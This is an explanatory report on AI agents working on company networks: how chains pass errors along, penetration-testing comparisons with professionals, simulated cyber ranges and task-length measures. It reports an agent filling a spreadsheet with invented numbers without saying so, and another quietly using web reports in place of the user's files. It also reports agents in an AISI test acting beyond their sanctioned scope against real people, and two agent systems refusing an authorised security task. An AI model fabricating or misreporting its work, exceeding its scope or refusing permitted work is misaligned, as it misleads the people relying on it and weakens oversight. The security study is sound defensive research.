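# AI agents on a company network: speed, scale and how errors pass from agent to agent

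## What these agents are and how companies connect them

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model plans a step towards a goal, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, but the loop and access to the right programs let it search a company's records, open a support ticket or change the settings on a server. Many companies now give agents accounts on their internal networks, mainly to save staff time, and some use one agent's output as another's input. A mistake by the first agent then becomes part of the second agent's input, and the work may pass through several more agents before any person looks at it.

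### The loop and its parts

Suppose someone in an IT department asks an agent which laptops in one office lack last month's security update. The software around the model sends it the question and a list of the tools it may use. The model outputs a short text request to query the device database for that office. The software runs the query and adds the result, say 212 rows, to the text it sends the model on the next turn. Nine rows have no date for the last update, so the model outputs a request to contact those nine laptops directly. Seven respond and two are switched off. The model then writes an answer that lists the laptops without the update and mentions the two that did not respond, and the loop ends.

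In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model works out what to do next. The harness is the software that runs the loop. It turns the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model as new input, and it can also hold checkpoints where the loop stops until a person approves. The scaffold is the additional software that gives the model its memory and its tools, which are programs or services it can call, such as a network scanner or a ticket system. The model retains nothing of the task between turns, so the 212 rows stay available only because the harness sends them again. Reid and colleagues use "plan" to mean that the model produces text that would count as planning if a person had written it, and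 they don't claim that anything like human thought lies behind it.

An agent needs credentials as well as tools. The device database accepts requests only from programs with a valid password or key. The permissions attached to that credential determine what the agent can read or change, whatever requests the model generates. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed the people behind 86 systems in use or on trial. In one of their cases, the agent has the same access as the employee using it. In another, the agent can write bug reports for engineers but cannot change the live system.

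A good harness cannot make up for a weak model. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent improvement in agents to training inside the AI companies, including a method that rewards a model when a program can confirm that its answer is right. This helps explain why agents became good at software first, since code either passes its tests or fails them. Agents do worse where nothing checks the result quickly, as in legal work, where only a qualified lawyer can judge the output, and in long plans, where early errors compound over later steps. The models also fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks and misstate their own confidence, and a small change in the wording of a request can change the result.

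A chatbot would have answered the laptop question with instructions for looking the laptops up. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), written for Australian businesses, explains that agents also operate other systems and can manage a process of several steps. A fixed script is more like an agent than a chatbot is. A programmer could write one that queries the database and prints every laptop with an old date. It would be cheaper and faster than the agent and behave the same way every time, but it would have handled the nine blank dates only if the programmer had anticipated them. According to an earlier Gradient Institute report quoted in HRD's *New report warns of rising risks in multi-agent AI deployments*, agents handle more variety but are often less reliable, and it is often harder for people to interpret what happened.

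Many real systems fall between a script and an agent. Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had fixed the order of tasks in advance and left the agent free only within each task. One of these agents prepares insurance approvals for clinicians. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and it cannot change the order or choose a different goal.

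### Channels and arrangements

Reid and colleagues call a group of agents a multi-agent system when the agents can affect each other's actions or knowledge. This broad definition requires no special technology and includes agents that nobody meant to connect.

The simplest channel is a direct message, where software delivers text from one agent into the input of another. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 conference talks in which engineers described the agent systems they had built. In the larger systems, messages often wait in a queue until the receiving agent is free, and the software can retry them after a failure.

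An agent can also call another agent the way it calls a tool, by sending it a task and getting back a result. Unless the designers arrange otherwise, whatever the second agent did to produce the result stays in its own context (the text its model works from). When an agent starts another agent to do part of its task, the new one is called a sub-agent. The two may well run on the same model with the same instructions, but they count as separate agents because each has its own context and so may hold information the other lacks.

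Shared files connect agents more loosely. One agent edits a spreadsheet, and another agent reads it later, perhaps for an employee in another department. Neither agent needs a record that the other exists. Reid and colleagues found that different employees' assistants are already connected in this way, through documents, calendars and codebases.

Stored memory works similarly, but with a longer delay. Many systems let agents save notes for later use, and Su and colleagues describe designs in which several agents share one store. A note one agent saves in March can affect what another does in June, when the task that produced the note is long over and its details may be hard to recover.

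In each of these cases, text that one agent produced becomes part of the input another agent's model uses to work out its next step. The point where this happens is a handoff. A chain is two or more agents connected by handoffs, with later agents depending on earlier ones.

The simplest chain is a line, in which a first agent might read a customer query and pass it to a specialist to handle. Reid and colleagues found such lines in tightly controlled customer services, and they see little room for misunderstanding in them. Often only one agent is active at a time, and the specialist receives the whole original query, sometimes with a form the first agent has filled in. A line in which each agent sees only its predecessor's summary would lack that protection.

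Many systems instead have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. In a typical case described by the business magazine Raconteur, a supervising agent oversees three others, one that gathers market data, one that models the data and one that compiles the report. Agents can work at the same time on parts that do not depend on one another, but in this example each step needs the result of the one before, so the three agents work one after another. Engineers often draw such a system as a graph, with tasks as points and arrows showing which tasks need the results of others. Some orchestrators also check the work they receive, and some create new sub-agents during the job.

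In the third common arrangement, several agents work on the same question. They may take turns in a group chat, where each reads what the others have written, or they may answer separately while software counts their answers as votes. Companies do this to get more reliable answers, and it helps to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

Companies often combine these designs, and an orchestrator may well send its hardest question to a voting panel. Su and colleagues report advice from practitioners to start with as few agents as possible and add another only when it brings a measurable gain. Because engineers with the most elaborate systems have the most to present, conference talks are a good source for the range of designs but a poor guide to how often companies use them.

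### How companies use agents in 2026

Adoption figures vary widely with the sample. The highest official figure comes from a survey of British finance that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions in July and August and found agents in use at 30% of them and on trial at another 25%, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. Zhou's *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* summarises a study by a Hong Kong research institute that put the share at 13%, with a further 56% of institutions planning to adopt agents. Some of this spread must come from the word "agent" itself, since a bank can report using agents whether it has bought one coding assistant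 or automated half a department.

Across the wider economy, large companies are well ahead in adopting agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the figure stayed at 22%. Even 22% is probably high for businesses in general. A nationally representative US Census Bureau survey, analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that only 18% of firms used AI of any kind in a business function around the turn of the year, though these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

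Most of the agents in these counts have little freedom to act. In the British survey, only 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy, and the usual agent makes a recommendation that a person then decides on and carries out. Firms use agents for internal productivity, coding and messages to customers. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that fewer than 10% expected to let them approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. Pan and colleagues found similar limits in 2025, when 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Models were weaker then, so those limits have probably loosened since, but the British figures suggest that they have not loosened very far, at least in finance.

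An agent that isn't allowed to change anything can still read a lot of data, and its reports go to people or programs that can make changes. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the systems retrieved confidential data. Employees made up 52% of the users, partly because companies prefer to start where mistakes do less harm and colleagues can catch them. Of the large Hong Kong institutions, 90% had connected AI tools of some kind to their internal systems.

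Some agents already look after the network itself. Reid and colleagues list help-desk agents that sort tickets, reset passwords and grant access, and a Microsoft agent that responds to incidents across a company's infrastructure. The Australian telecoms company Telstra has trialled agents that detect an unplanned outage and move critical network applications to healthy hardware without waiting for an engineer.

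Reid and colleagues write that, as of mid-2026, companies have many agents but few build systems in which those agents work together by design. The two exceptions they name are coding products that start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel, and some tightly scoped services that pass work through a series of stages, like the customer-query line above. They had not yet seen a company deliberately link agents across several business functions, although products for doing so are on sale, including an orchestrator from the software company ServiceNow.

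This picture rests on consultations with a fairly small group (Reid and colleagues thank ten people for advice on industry practice), so it could easily have missed something. The survey by Pan and colleagues supports it, though. Only about 8% of the deployed agents mainly served other software, a category that includes other agents, and the rest served people. The best evidence against it comes from banking. In The Standard's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says*, a McKinsey partner says that banks' usual methods of limiting AI spending fail with agents, because the agents communicate with each other and the charges quickly add up. That is one consultant's remark, without figures on how many agents do this, and coding tools with their many sub-agents could account for a good part of it. Still, it came some months after the Australian consultations, and the field moves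 fast. It is reasonable to conclude that interaction between agents is rare outside coding but becoming less so, although nobody has counted the agents that interact by accident through a shared document.

### A chain of five agents

A company might set up five agents in a line to find and fix weaknesses in its own machines, such as outdated programs, insecure settings and anything else an attacker could use to get in.

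The scanning agent lists every machine on the network and notes what each one is for. It can run a network scanner and search the company's inventory, and its credentials let it read but not change anything. The ranking agent checks the software on each machine against a database of known flaws and ranks the weaknesses by urgency. It relies on the scanning agent's notes to judge how much each machine matters to the business. For each weakness, the planning agent decides whether to install an update, change a setting, or switch off a machine that nobody needs. The fixing agent carries out the plan, and its credentials let it alter or shut down machines across the network. The reporting agent writes an account of the work for the head of security.

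Companies already give agents jobs similar to each of these. Most have not yet gone as far as connecting all five and letting the fourth make changes.

One of the machines is a server that holds the live database of customer orders. The company set it up for testing two years ago, and its network name still contains the word "test". Its inventory record lists no owner because the engineer responsible for it has left. The scan runs at night, when hardly any orders come in, so it detects almost no traffic. The scanning agent reasonably but wrongly lists the server as an unused test machine.

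## How an agent works its way through a company network

The scanning agent mislabelled the orders server at one step of a long job, and a false entry can get into the record at any other step.

A host is any machine with its own address on a network, such as a laptop, a server or a printer. A subnet is a block of neighbouring addresses, which a company often reserves for one office or one type of machine. Equipment at the edge of the subnet can control which traffic enters and leaves.

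*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of agents working their way through a real network. The researchers built an agent system called ARTEMIS and ran it on the computer science networks of a large university. ARTEMIS does penetration testing, which means trying to break into a network with the owner's permission so that the owner can fix the weak points.

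### From the scope to the final report

The job starts with a scope, which lists the addresses the agent may touch and the actions it must avoid. ARTEMIS first turns its instructions into a long, nested to-do list. If someone leaves a subnet out of the scope, the final report will omit its hosts but look just as complete. An agent can also go beyond a correct scope. None did so in the university study, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

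Next the agent looks for hosts it can reach. It runs a scanner that sends a short request to each address in the address ranges, records any reply, and lists the hosts it finds and the services each one offers. Some working machines ignore the first kind of request, so ARTEMIS tried silent addresses again by a second method. An address that still doesn't reply may have a host, because a laptop may be switched off or a firewall may have discarded the request. If the agent records "no host" instead of "no reply", an agent using that record later has no reason to check the address again.

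A large network has too many hosts to examine closely, so the agent uses the host list, the machines' names and whatever records it can find to make a shorter list in order of priority. Much of this is guesswork, because the only evidence is often a name and a few services. At this step, the agent mislabels the orders server as an "unused test machine". People also miss things at this stage. One professional in the study noticed a directory server (a machine that stores an organisation's accounts) and never went back to it, although other participants reported it as a weakness. ARTEMIS examined a directory server as soon as its scan found one.

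ARTEMIS could do that because it splits up the work. Its orchestrator, which Lin and colleagues call the supervisor, starts a sub-agent to examine a promising host and carries on with other tasks. A separate module writes the sub-agent's instructions, including suggested tools and a reminder of the scope. When the sub-agent finishes, it sends back a message with its results. Errors can pass in both directions. If the supervisor wrongly assumes that a test server is unused, an instruction to "check the unused test server" passes that mistake to a sub-agent that has seen none of the evidence. A sub-agent that overstates its results misleads the supervisor. The supervisor can open a sub-agent's full log, but every log it reads takes up space in its context.

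As results arrive, the supervisor writes notes for itself and updates the to-do list. The notes have to be short, and the first detail it cuts is usually how the agent came to believe something. For example, it might write "unused test server" whether the agent confirmed this with the owner or guessed it from the server's name.

On a long job the accumulated text eventually outgrows the context, so ARTEMIS works in sessions. When the supervisor concludes that it has nothing more to do, the software summarises the session, clears the context and starts again from the summary, sometimes with a different model as supervisor. This let ARTEMIS keep going for 16 hours, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex declared itself finished in under 20 minutes. But each new session depends on what the summary kept. If the summary leaves out the doubt about a finding, the next supervisor will treat that finding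 as settled.

A checking module examines each finding before it leaves the system. The module first rejects any finding that does not describe a plausible weakness, falls outside the scope or repeats an earlier one. It then tries to reproduce the weakness and, if it succeeds, assigns a severity and writes the report. If a finding fails, the module sends it back to the supervisor with the reason.

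When an agent checks a result by trying again, it can repeat its original mistake. ARTEMIS once reported that it had got into a device with a factory-set password, but the login had failed. It had relied on the web's standard success code, which the device returned only because the login page had loaded again. Anyone looking at the screen would have noticed the failure. Repeating the request would produce the same code, so a check based only on the code would probably confirm the error.

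The final report can also mislead by giving a true finding the wrong severity. ARTEMIS rated open access to an environmental monitoring system's settings as high severity, while the study's assessment rated it low. Some of the professionals also overrated findings. In the chain of five agents, an error like this would put a trivial repair ahead of an urgent one.

### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

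Lin and colleagues recruited ten security professionals, paid each $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. The network had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets, and participants could reach five of the subnets only through the university's private connection. It was reasonably well kept, with monthly scans for weaknesses and deadlines for fixing them. Each participant had an account with a student's permissions. Because real users depended on these machines, a researcher watched every agent throughout and could stop it at any moment, while the university's IT staff monitored the network.

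ARTEMIS ran in two versions. One used OpenAI's GPT-5 for both the supervisor and the sub-agents. The other, mixed version rotated the supervisor role among five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Each version ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted towards the comparison.

A participant's score was the sum of the points for each valid finding. A finding earned 8 points if the weakness was critical, 5 if high severity, 3 if medium, 2 if low and 1 if informational. It could also earn points for how hard the weakness was to detect and to exploit. A participant who confirmed a weakness without demonstrating its effect lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them. For example, a critical weakness with 2 points for detection and 6 for exploitation was worth 8 + 2 + 6 = 16 points with a demonstration and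 8 + 2 − 1.2 = 8.8 without one.

| Participant | Rank | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
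| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and 9 of its 11 findings were valid. The people who designed the scoring had also built ARTEMIS, so their choice of weights could have favoured it. However, the mixed version stays in the top three on other measures. It ranks second on severity points alone, and third on difficulty alone or on the number of valid findings.

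ARTEMIS was less accurate than its rank suggests. The ten professionals submitted 71 findings, and the assessors rejected two, one of them a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, and the assessors rejected seven. All seven had presumably passed the checking module, since ARTEMIS submits only what the module approves. Of the GPT-5 version's 11 findings, one was a duplicate and four were not valid weaknesses. If these 11 findings had gone straight to a planning agent, more than a third of the repairs would have been for problems that did not exist.

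Many of the differences between ARTEMIS and the professionals came from how each used a computer. ARTEMIS works through typed commands and struggles with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a Windows machine that anyone could control through a web page showing its screen. ARTEMIS looked at the same kind of page, reported some minor faults in its settings and moved on. Working in text helped ARTEMIS with one old server. Modern browsers refused to load the server's outdated login page, so none of the professionals got in, but both versions of ARTEMIS read the page as text and found that the server was insecure.

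Lin and colleagues also gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that people had found but ARTEMIS had missed. With enough hints, it found each one at least once. They conclude that ARTEMIS had the technical skill but often failed to recognise what was worth investigating. It also tended to find something minor on a host, report it and move on.

The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5 beat five professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, two inside Codex and none inside CyAgent, a simpler research agent. Three other agent systems found nothing, because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled at the early survey. ARTEMIS ran at most eight sub-agents at once and averaged just under three, so even it spent much of its time on only a few hosts.

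The GPT-5 version cost $18.21 an hour and the mixed version $59, compared with about $60 for a professional. At those rates, ten hours of work cost about $30 per valid finding for the GPT-5 version, $66 for the mixed version and $87 for the professionals. The agents' figures cover only the charges for using the models. They exclude the wages of the researcher who watched each session and of the people who removed the false findings, either of which could offset much of the saving.

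The IT staff knew about the study and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked, which made the test easier than a real one. But it was also shorter than a real penetration test, which usually lasts one or two weeks and would give people time to follow up what they had noticed. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, so luck may account for part of the gap between them. All the models date from 2025, so their scores are little guide to what an agent can do at the end of 2026, although the design of the system and the places where it went wrong remain informative.

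### Simulated company networks

For newer models, the best evidence comes from AISI, which builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model gets without human help. A full attack on one of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The network is small, with four subnets and about 20 hosts, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. By May a later version of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. However, AISI noted that its simulations at that stage had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, which made the network an easy target.

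The latest result, from 1 December 2026, is for a much harder network called Zero Energy. Designers of earlier simulations had planted a route for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy has no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest description of the design. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it keeps separate account systems for the company's general business, its administrators and its researchers. Its internal traffic is protected, and its machines run software that blocks malicious programs. A model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and its goal is to gain control of the research division's Windows systems.

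Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, although it had earlier achieved the best result on The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

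The models combined what they had learned on different machines, tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools as needed. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. It suggests that agents can now stay on track through a long task much better than ARTEMIS did. It is weaker evidence that their records are accurate, because success in Zero Energy means reaching a single goal. A wrong guess about a host wastes some of the model's time, but the next failed attempt usually exposes the mistake, which doesn't happen when an agent is compiling an inventory.

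Zero Energy also differs from a defended company network. Its machines had automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, responded to what it detected. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards against hacking, as well as a Windows security feature that did not work properly in the simulation. The network had no real users, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old equipment that most companies have. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start, so they did not have to break in from outside.

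An active defender can greatly limit what an attacking agent achieves. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an attacking agent on the same simulated networks with and without defending agents. On two networks, one of 6 hosts and one of 30, the attacker captured every target when there was no defence and none against the most effective defence. On a simulated corporate network, defence slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and cut the number of hosts it took over by 45%. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company with a commercial interest in such agents, and they did not test the two Astra models. The results don't show how Zero Energy would have gone with a defender in it.

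Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but adds that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. The advice that follows is to know who owns every connected system, fix weaknesses within hours, and take old systems offline if nobody can scan, update or monitor them.

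The advice is sensible, but few companies could fix weaknesses within hours by hand, so it gives the company in the example a reason to let agents make changes. That is risky because a server with no recorded owner and the word "test" in its name looks very much like something to take offline.

### Maintenance, tickets and outages

Much of the defending agents' work was ordinary maintenance, such as tightening the settings on each machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared a small model, alias2-mini, with Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.6. On the simpler networks, alias2-mini kept the attacker out as well as Opus did and finished its first round of changes in 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 for Opus. On the corporate network, it detected the attacker ten times faster and removed malicious software that Opus had left in place, which would have looked like a success in a log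 of the session. But it failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 hosts, as many as with no defender.

Agents can also look for faults without changing anything. In July 2026 AISI described an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigured settings. The exercise followed the same steps as the scanning and ranking agents, on a system whose owners were available to say which findings were real.

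The help-desk agents that Reid and colleagues describe go through a shorter version of the same steps. If an employee reports that a shared folder no longer opens, the agent reads the ticket, looks up the employee's account and compares its permissions with those of the rest of the team. It finds the account missing from one group and adds it back. But if the employee moved to another team last week and the personnel database is out of date, the agent has just restored access that someone removed on purpose. The employee can now open the folder and has no reason to complain. If the agent had wrongly refused access, the employee would have filed a second ticket within the hour, so the help desk will tend to hear about access wrongly refused and miss access wrongly granted.

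During an outage, the agent has more data to examine and less time to examine it. Suppose 40 hosts stop responding within a minute. The agent reads their logs, looks for recent changes, consults the network map and finds that the hosts share a single switch. It restarts the switch, the hosts come back, and it records the switch as the cause. But if the cause was a brief power failure that ended during the restart, the hosts would have come back anyway. The incident history would then contain a false cause and a repair that appears to have worked, and an agent that searches the history during the next outage will find both.

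## Speed, scale and the limits of human review

An agent and a tired engineer could both blame an outage on the wrong switch, but the engineer handles one outage at a time and stops at the end of the shift. Agents differ from human staff in how long each task takes, how many copies can work at once, how many hours they can work without rest and how similar the copies are. All four affect how far a mistake spreads before a person notices it.

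### Four differences from human workers

Agents' advantages in speed, working hours and number of copies multiply. If an agent resolves a help-desk ticket in an eighth of the time a technician needs, and works all 168 hours of the week instead of the technician's 40, it could do the work of about 34 technicians (8 × 168 ÷ 40). Ten copies could do the work of 336. Real agents fall well short of this because they wait for slow programs, new tickets and people's answers. Even ARTEMIS usually ran far fewer sub-agents at once than it could have.

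Extra copies of an agent help only when a job splits into independent parts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, makes this distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people or agents could share them out. Debugging a complex system doesn't split up like this, because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts. In the chain of five agents, listing and labelling machines can be split up like the maths problems. A company can run a separate copy of the scanning agent for every subnet, but the copies can then mislabel machines on every subnet within the same hour.

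Similarity between copies of an agent changes the pattern of mistakes, though it doesn't increase output. Suppose each of 20 technicians looks after one office and has a 5% chance of treating any machine with no recorded owner as unused. On average, one technician makes this mistake, affecting one office. Now suppose 20 copies of one agent do the job, with a 5% chance that their shared model and instructions lead them all to make the same mistake. The average is still one office, but there is a 95% chance that no office is affected and a 5% chance that all 20 are.

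Real copies are less uniform than this, because a model's output varies from run to run. METR reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded at every attempt on about a third of the tasks, failed at every attempt on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If every attempt were a coin toss, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks, instead of two-thirds. Some of this consistency arises because certain tasks are harder for everyone, including people. Still, a company that gives a failed task to a second copy of the same agent should often expect a second failure.

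### Agents and freelancers on the same tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares the speed of people and agents most directly. The researchers hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Four agent set-ups did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. A program scored each result at a series of checkpoints.

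On tasks that both freelancers and agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o (96.2% less) and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 (90.4% less). The cost estimate leaves out ChatGPT Agent and Manus, and it doesn't include the pay of anyone who checks the work.

Wang and colleagues also report that the agents took 96.4% fewer actions on these tasks, but the human and agent counts are not comparable. A recording tool logged a person's typing as many short actions, whereas an agent could write an entire file in one. People also added actions by switching back and forth between typing and clicking. The human total depends heavily on how the software groups keystrokes. Across all the tasks, an average human session contained 5,831 raw actions, or 981 after the researchers merged consecutive keystrokes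 and scrolls. The agents averaged 34, which is 99.4% fewer than the raw count and 96.6% fewer than the merged count.

The agents' success rates were also 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some of their failures were hard to see. One task, which people found trivial, was to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. An agent that could not read the scans filled the spreadsheet with plausible invented numbers and did not mention this in its written reasoning. In another task, an agent had trouble with the company reports the user had supplied, so it used reports it found on the web instead.

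A reviewer who relied on a summary of the agent's steps would probably miss such a substitution. Wang and colleagues built software that labels each stage of a recorded session with its apparent goal. For agents, the labels often just restated the user's instruction. The software might label a stage as extracting data from five receipts when the agent had made up five entries.

### Task lengths and newer models

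These models are now well out of date. METR, whose published measurements include models from the spring of 2026, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. They often write code in one go and need to look up less information. METR gives no exact figure because speed varies with the company that runs the model and the software around it.

METR is better known for estimating how long a task an agent can manage. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take, then runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If a person needs time t, the probability that the agent succeeds is

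p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, known as its 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 16 hours and b = 1, for example, an agent would succeed on half of 16-hour tasks and 80% of four-hour tasks.

METR's chart of 80% horizons, which Naam reproduces in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rises from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. METR's latest update, published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended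 ones. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend is more certain than any single estimate. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and in May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Long tasks are expensive to time, and in January METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, relying on estimates for the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.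 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks barely get harder for an AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

A 16-hour horizon measures the time a person needs for a task, not how long an agent works alone. The people METR times are more like new hires than experienced employees, because they come to each task fresh. The tasks are also self-contained enough for a program to score. According to METR's own list of differences from real work, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, none of the tasks involves other agents and very few punish mistakes. Both differences matter a great deal on a company network. If an agent shuts down the orders server, it stops the company's orders, even if its next attempt at the task succeeds.

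METR does not publish horizons at 99% reliability either, because it would need many more tasks to measure them. With h = 16 hours and b = 1, the curve gives a 99% horizon of just under ten minutes, but Fithian found that the curve fits badly in this range.

Success rates on real work are lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 35% of those that involved starting it. Agents on a company network may well show a similar gap between monitoring machines and changing them.

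From such data, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's benchmark give tasks 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap comes from whose speed is used to measure task length, since an expert in a field can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers in METR's sample. The rest probably reflects messier work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly complete work can need substantial human correction.

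### Scripts and the Knight Capital loss

An ordinary script is faster than any agent, and its copies are identical. It has no discretion, so it repeats a wrong action for as long as the conditions that trigger it hold. On 1 August 2012, automated trading software of this kind made trades over about 45 minutes that lost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

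Knight's software, which ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. That summer Knight installed new code that reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not tested the function again. The new code should have replaced Power Peg on every server, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the installation.

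When the market opened, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending out smaller orders because its counter no longer worked. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 a second.

Knight's staff had several chances to limit the damage. In the 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring program did not display the limit, raise an alarm or stop orders, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to repair the live system by removing the new code from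 the seven good servers, which switched on Power Peg there too. Knight later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC described as its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

An agent would have been far slower than Power Peg, since a model needs time for each turn, and it might have noticed that an order was already complete. But an agent's discretion can make a flaw harder to contain, because one flaw can lead to many different actions. Power Peg's wrong orders all had the same cause and form, so an automatic limit on the firm's total position could have stopped them. An agent that treats machines without owners as unused may shut one down, delete another's backups and close a support ticket about a third, with a plausible reason each time.

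### How much a reviewer can check

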